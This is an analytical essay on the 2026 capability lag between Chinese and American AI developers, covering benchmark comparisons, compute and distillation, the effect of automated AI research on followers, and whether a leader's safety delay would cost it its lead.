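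*How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Private tests are often newer and involve longer tasks, where the leaders may have a real advantage, so tuning to the public tests probably doesn't explain all of the four-month difference.

Unreleased models also make the lag look too short. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public got a comparable model only when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Using the public release date therefore places that level of capability three and a half months too late, and learning when a company actually finished a model will lengthen the measured lag. Followers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for safety more thoroughly before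 release, which could add about a month to the lag.

It is less clear how much this affects K3. Its backward lag depends on when OpenAI finished the models that K3 matched, and Mythos Preview was well above that level. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models, but that claim is about the forward lag, the distance K3 still has to cover.

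At least one bias works the other way, because an evaluator that uses the same instructions for every model may underestimate an unfamiliar one. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. If other Chinese models need special handling that they don't get, tests will exaggerate their lag. This bias seems smaller than the other two, so the true lag in mid-2026 was probably closer to CAISI's six to eight months than to the Artificial Analysis index's two or three.

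### The position in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. New models from the leaders lengthen the forward lag, because the follower has further to go. They don't affect the backward lag, because they don't change the date when the frontier passed K3's level.

The backward lag grows by a month every month until a follower releases something better. K3 was roughly level with the American frontier of early February, so by early December it was ten months behind. Other Chinese companies had released newer models by then. The Business Times reports that on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai says can match models with two to three trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion. If GLM-5.4 was only as good as K3, it was nine to ten months behind at release. If it was much better, the lag was shorter.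 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that week of a lag of up to nine months.

If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and releases models less often, its average lag will grow. If each model comes out five months behind the frontier and Moonshot releases one every six months, its lag rises from 5 to 11 months between releases and averages 8. With a release every year, the lag rises to 17 months and averages 11. China's overall lag may rise less, because other companies can release a better model between Moonshot's releases. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan.

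A test from the autumn suggests that the gap is still wide on long professional tasks. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, models do the work of a tax specialist and pass only if they meet 95 percent of the marking criteria. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent of the time. The best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6 percent, and K3 never passed. Surge AI designed the test itself and sells services to AI developers. Scores this low could also owe a lot to chance. But the result would be surprising if Chinese models were within 3 percent of the frontier on most kinds of work.

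### Do the developers with the most compute lead?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, which is the best evidence that compute matters. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent more than Anthropic. No developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute has ever led the ECI.

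Still, this is close to a single observation. The United States also has more AI researchers with frontier experience, more capital and more paying customers, and it had all three before 2023. Any of these could explain an unbroken American lead about as well as chips can. Comparing developers within each country removes some of these differences.

In China, DeepSeek has about a tenth as much compute as Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, yet the models that evaluators treated as the country's best in 2026 came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Part of the reason may be that ByteDance doesn't publish most of its best models, and evaluators such as CAISI have mostly tested models they could download. ByteDance also uses its chips for other work, including consumer products and Seedance, which Gul ranks among the most capable video generators, so a company's total compute can be a poor guide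 to how much it uses for the kind of model being compared.

Alibaba is a useful second case because its models have published scores. It released Qwen 3.6 Max as a preview on 20 April 2026, the same day the much smaller Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. The models scored 150.2 and 151.6 respectively on the ECI, a difference well within the margin of error.

The comparison among American companies is clearer. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have had ample compute, but Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it roughly matched the best models of July 2025. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed it with perhaps an eighth of the compute. The table shows this pair and three others from Epoch's data. Each pair starts with the model that used more compute.

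| Models | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio | ECI scores | Release of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 88 | 138.7 and 139.3 | 4 weeks earlier |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 141.6 and 141.8 | 3 months later |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 147.4 and 150.0 | 4 weeks later |
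| Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 145.3 and 145.1 | 6 weeks later |

In every pair, the model with less training compute did about as well or better. These pairs aren't a random sample, and some of the compute figures are outsiders' guesses. The figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are the most speculative. The last pair is also slightly unfair to Alibaba, because the tested version of Qwen3-Max wasn't a reasoning model. But an 88-fold difference is too large for bad estimates to explain, so how a developer uses its compute can evidently matter more than how much it has.

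The second pair gives a rough idea of how large the extra efficiency might be. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, three months of progress reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. That leaves a factor of about 5 to explain. We can't determine from the scores whether distillation accounts for most of it or DeepSeek had better methods than Anthropic for that kind of training, though either could be true.

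### Compute-rich companies that don't lead

Meta and xAI failed to hold the lead, but their compute may still have helped them. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached two months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released the day before Muse Spark, scored 149.9. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 136.6 to 150.0 between September 2024 and August 2025, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, Meta was about four months ahead of Z.ai. K3 reached Muse Spark's level in July, three months after Meta.

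Developers rank in a similar order on Surge AI's tax test. Meta's best model passed 6 percent of the time and xAI's passed 5 percent, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and well ahead of every Chinese model. The French developer Mistral AI scored zero, as did Moonshot and Alibaba. Export controls don't prevent Mistral from buying chips, but it has far less money to spend on them than Meta does.

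American companies with plenty of compute tend to stay within a few months of one another, and Chinese companies tend to follow a few months later. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. If rivals with similar compute can be two or three months apart, then differences between the two countries, including compute, explain perhaps three to five months of a Chinese lag of five to eight months.

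This fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a developer needs a lot of compute to compete for the lead but other things decide who takes the lead. K3, which by some measures brought China closer to the frontier than any earlier model, may support this version too. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for K3's development, so Moonshot didn't build it on a small stock of domestic chips. Meituan is a partial counterexample, since Gul reports that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat quickly became one of the three most used models on a popular marketplace, but use depends on price as well as capability.

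A better test would follow one pair of countries over time and check whether the lag grew when the compute gap did. Lags in cybersecurity and on the Artificial Analysis index have shortened since 2024, while Epoch's figure for open-weight models has barely changed. But no consistent yearly series exists for the compute gap, and even the estimates for 2026 differ widely. The lags and the compute gap are both too uncertain for the history so far to confirm or refute the hypothesis.

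### Why the formula fits too easily

The catch-up formula gave lags of 8 to 15 months for a tenfold compute gap and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, or 4 to 8 months if distillation cuts the compute needed to a third. The observed average lags of four to eight months fall within this combined range, and they fit best if followers distil or if their compute grows very quickly.

This agreement is weak evidence. The formula calculates a forward lag and most of the measurements are of backward lags, though the difference is small if both sides improve steadily. The bigger problem is that the formula has five inputs and nobody has measured any of them precisely, so different combinations of plausible values can produce the same lag. Each row below gives a lag of about seven months, Epoch's average for Chinese models.

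| Compute gap | Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute | Saving from distillation | Delay in getting methods | Extra lag if the compute gap doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 6 times | Grows fivefold each year | None | None | 2 months |
| 10 times | 6 times | Constant | 3.5 times | None | 5 months |
| 30 times | 6 times | Grows fivefold each year | 4 times | None | 2 months |
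| 10 times | 16 times | Grows fivefold each year | None | 1 month | 2 months |
| None | 6 times | Constant | None | 7 months | 5 months |

The follower in the first row trails the leader only because it has fewer chips, while the follower in the last row trails only because it learns each method seven months late. Both lag by seven months, so a researcher who knew only the lag couldn't tell which cause was responsible.

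The rows have very different implications for policy. If the leaders stopped all distillation, the follower in the second row would fall more than eight months further behind and the one in the third row nearly five. The others would be unaffected. Keeping methods secret for longer would set back every follower, and it would be the only thing holding back the one in the last row.

People who look at Chinese models closely have the same difficulty. mtslive, in *America First*, thinks K3 certainly borrowed something from American models, but also credits Moonshot's talented staff and techniques invented by Chinese developers, and asks how anyone could work out the share of each. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which consists of domestic compute, talent and data, and a part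 that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips as well as distillation, espionage and practice tasks bought from American suppliers. They would rather know what the lag would be if American companies slowed down. That can't be inferred from today's lag, because a follower that depends on copying would run out of things to copy as it caught up, whereas one with strong methods of its own could keep going.

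To separate the causes, we would need one to change while the others stayed the same. That almost happened in late 2026, but the United States restricted rented chips just as OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at stopping distillation. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, either change could be responsible. Comparing them with Mistral might help to separate the two effects, because the leaders' defences against distillation also apply to Mistral, but the new chip limits do not.

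## Would compute hold followers back more once AI does AI research?

A capability lag measures how far a follower's best model trails the leader's. A follower can close that lag and still do far less with its model than the leader, because compute also limits how many copies it can run, how many people it can serve and how many experiments it can try.

Suppose a leader with 700,000 B300-equivalents and a follower with 70,000 have equally good models, both the size of DeepSeek's V3. On the earlier assumptions, each chip can supply about 526 people with a million tokens a day. The follower could serve about 37 million people at that rate if it used its chips for nothing else. The leader could serve as many with a tenth of its chips, leaving 630,000 for research or more customers.

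Lennart Heim makes this case for the United States in the RAND commentary. He compares AI to manufacturing, where a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but a competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more sales and can try out more new products. Export controls therefore can't easily prevent any single training run, and do more to limit everything else a country does with AI. Heim also describes AI systems as virtual employees. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many of them to work, including on AI research.

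Heim's predictions have a mixed record. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they fell slightly short. Heim also thought scarce compute would limit the number of Chinese companies at the frontier. No Chinese company led in 2026, though several were only months behind.

### When chips become researchers

Until now, a follower short of chips could partly compensate with researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute but equal research labour therefore progresses at 35 percent of the leader's rate.

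Once a model can do a researcher's job, compute becomes research labour. A developer with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many automated researchers, and also a tenth as many experiments. Both terms in the formula now fall:

10^−0.55 × 10^−0.45 = 10^−1, or 10 percent

So a tenfold gap in compute becomes a tenfold gap in the rate of discovery. The leader's discoveries also improve its models and reduce the compute they need, so it can run more and better AI researchers on the same chips. If the follower has to make every discovery itself, its lag keeps growing.

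A leader with ten times the follower's research effort would probably make discoveries less than ten times as fast. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and if ten times the effort yields only three times the discoveries, the follower makes them at about a third of the leader's rate. Ideas also get harder to find, which slows the leader first.

The change would also be gradual, because AI won't take over every research task at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose two developers employ equally many people, but the leader's chips can do ten times as much work as its staff, while the follower's chips can do only as much as its staff. Tadepalli's formula puts the follower's research capacity at 47 percent of the leader's when half the tasks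 are automated, and at 18 percent when nine tenths are. The staffing and chip figures are invented, but they show how having as many human researchers as the leader helps the follower less as automation spreads.

### How much research do agents do already?

In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without human help, the tasks that researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

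The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, well above a junior researcher's pay of about $350,000, although running the agents costs OpenAI less than it would charge a customer. At the rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, use rises tenfold in less than three and a half months, so agents will soon take chips from other work unless the growth slows.

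OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A follower with the same number of researchers, equally efficient models and a tenth of the chips to run them could manage just over half a workday of agent time per researcher per day. But running time is a poor measure of useful work. Researchers at OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pre-training.

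OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much compute would slow research by 15 percent, and losing that much staff by 24 percent. Agents worth either sacrifice would therefore speed research up by 17 to 32 percent, which is useful but far from an explosion.

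Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. The two results also measure different things. Researchers might value their agents modestly while the company's models improve quickly for several reasons.

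### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. How much a large supply of research labour would speed up progress depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, just as each lorry needs one driver. If it is above 1, a company can do well with a lot of one and little of the other.

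The standard formula, with equal weights for simplicity, is:

research effort = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, this becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. In the table below, the leader starts with one unit of each, and the follower starts with an equally large human staff but a tenth of the compute. Automation then gives the leader 100 units of labour and the follower 10, but neither gets new chips. The table shows each developer's pace as a multiple of the leader's pace before automation.

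| Elasticity | Follower before automation | Leader after automation | Follower after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

After automation, the follower works at a tenth of the leader's pace whatever the elasticity. The elasticity affects how much ground the follower loses when automation arrives. It loses the most if labour easily replaces compute, because its human staff had been making up for its shortage of chips. If labour can't replace compute at all, the follower was already working at a tenth of the leader's pace, so automation doesn't put it further behind that pace.

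A follower can reach the leader's present level sooner even as it falls further behind. At an elasticity of 2.58, and if efficiency rises sixfold a year at the leader's old pace, a follower working alone would have needed nearly three years to reach that level with human researchers. With automated researchers it needs between four and five months, but by then the leader is far ahead.

The top and bottom rows roughly match the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

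However, experiments also have to grow as models do, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments take more compute as the largest models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

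So the same data support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for that year has almost the opposite split, with final runs taking about a tenth of all research compute. A constant error wouldn't change the elasticity, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

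Most work from 2026 does not measure this elasticity. Greenblatt's formula assumes a value of 1. Tadepalli uses 0.61, but that number describes how well one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments and tests only whether AI labour can replace human labour fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In 49 percent of simulations, it could. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves.

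The second version seems closer to how AI research works, since developers need to test methods near full scale. But an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra chips, which is hard to reconcile with what companies pay them. A value somewhat below 1 is a reasonable guess. In that case, automation would speed up the leader's research by much less than it increased the leader's research labour, and most of the follower's disadvantage would come from its existing shortage of experiments.

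### One national project

The best-known forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even as AI takes over AI research. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group's *Why America Wins* replies that "it all comes down to compute".

The reply starts from an estimate that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. It then assumes that China pools its chips much more than America does. From 2026, China puts two thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world's total, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. America's lead in chips is therefore 5 to 1 between the countries, but only 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1 between their leading projects. The reply also assumes that China steals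 American algorithmic secrets and finished model weights.

Both assumptions favour China, so the forecast is less one-sided than its title. A follower that steals the leader's weights has equally good automated researchers, and its remaining handicap is that it can run fewer of them.

By late 2026, though, China's chips were apparently still spread among rival companies, with Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all releasing competing models. American compute may be concentrating faster than the AI Futures Project expected. The chip analyst Dylan Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that the two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable compute, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If one of them had 30 percent of the world's chips, it would have three times as many as the imagined Chinese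 project.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that China could make up for its missing chips with talent. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold if compute stayed the same. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent "barely even registers". That seems too dismissive, because if each doubling of researchers sped up progress by the same proportion, two to four times the talent would make progress 40 to 90 percent faster. This would offset a good part of a compute gap of 1.5 or 2 to 1, at least until automated researchers outnumbered human ones.

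The answer also depends on timing. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to fall in 2027 and 2028, before Chinese factories can make enough good chips. If it comes in the 2030s instead, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

### Doubts about the feedback loop

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated how much automation would speed up AI research in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They disagree mainly about whether better AIs could keep getting far more progress out of a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, until they achieved something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo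 also thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date is 2040.

One reason compute might hold followers back more once AI does AI research is that some methods pay off only at large scale. Tom Davidson and James Tillman's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) discusses this problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Even a million of them might reject the next Transformer after small tests, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would make that mistake more often.

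If Erdil is right, the effect on followers depends on why the feedback loop weakens. If good ideas become scarce, the leader runs short first and followers narrow the gap. If experiments are the bottleneck, everyone slows down, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still run only a tenth as many experiments. Someone can therefore doubt the intelligence explosion and still expect compute to hold followers back.

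### What if the discoveries leak?

A gap in the rate of discovery matters much less if followers soon learn what the leader has discovered. The AI Futures Project itself thinks algorithmic secrets leak all the time. Governments could crack down on leaks, but researchers might quit if they were shut away on a military base without phones.

With a tenfold compute gap, constant compute and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the catch-up formula gives a lag of 15 months, plus any delay in getting the leader's methods. If automation makes everyone's methods improve 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure for Anthropic, the 15 months fall to 8. So when discoveries leak, faster research shortens the part of the lag that compute causes, because the follower also benefits from the leader's automated researchers.

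The delay in getting the methods doesn't shrink, and the leader now makes more progress during each month of it. With a three-month delay, the follower's total lag falls from 18 months to 11, but the leader makes as much progress in those 11 months as it used to make in 21. The follower is therefore further behind in capability, even though it trails by fewer months.

Knowledge may also leak more slowly. Automated researchers don't change jobs, and a leader can use a model for research for months before any outsider can query it. But a thief who stole one model's weights would get the skills of the whole automated staff, so the leader's advantage would depend on security at least as much as on chips.

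### How long can a leader afford to wait?

The longer followers lag, the more time a leader can spend on safety without losing its place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a significantly more capable model shouldn't help to build future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states "must not" build AI first, and still favours export controls, so his proposal depends on the leader having enough of a lead to allow the delay.

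The wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

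The measured lags for Chinese models in 2026 ranged from about two to eight months. A leader that delays full automation of AI research by two months would still get there six months ahead if the true lag is eight months, but at about the same time as the follower if it is two. For white-collar work, an eight-month lead would shrink to between three and four and a half months, and a leader that started two months ahead would end up one and a half to three months behind.

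These subtractions are right only if the follower keeps its pace when the leader slows down. A follower that relies on distillation or leaked methods would slow down too, so the leader would lose less of its lead by waiting. But if the leader sells a new model during the waiting period, a follower in another country could use it for research before the leader's own staff can. The rule would work better if the leader also controlled who used the model for AI research.

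Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay Anthropic's two milestones by two and four weeks, so even a leader two months ahead would still be ahead. Tighter export controls might let a leader wait longer without losing its lead, since doubling the compute gap adds two to five months to followers' lag in most of the earlier examples. A leader can't count on automated research to lengthen its lead in the same way, because the waiting period restricts that research.

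Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. If he is right, even an eight-month lag would provide only a small part of the time needed, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with China.
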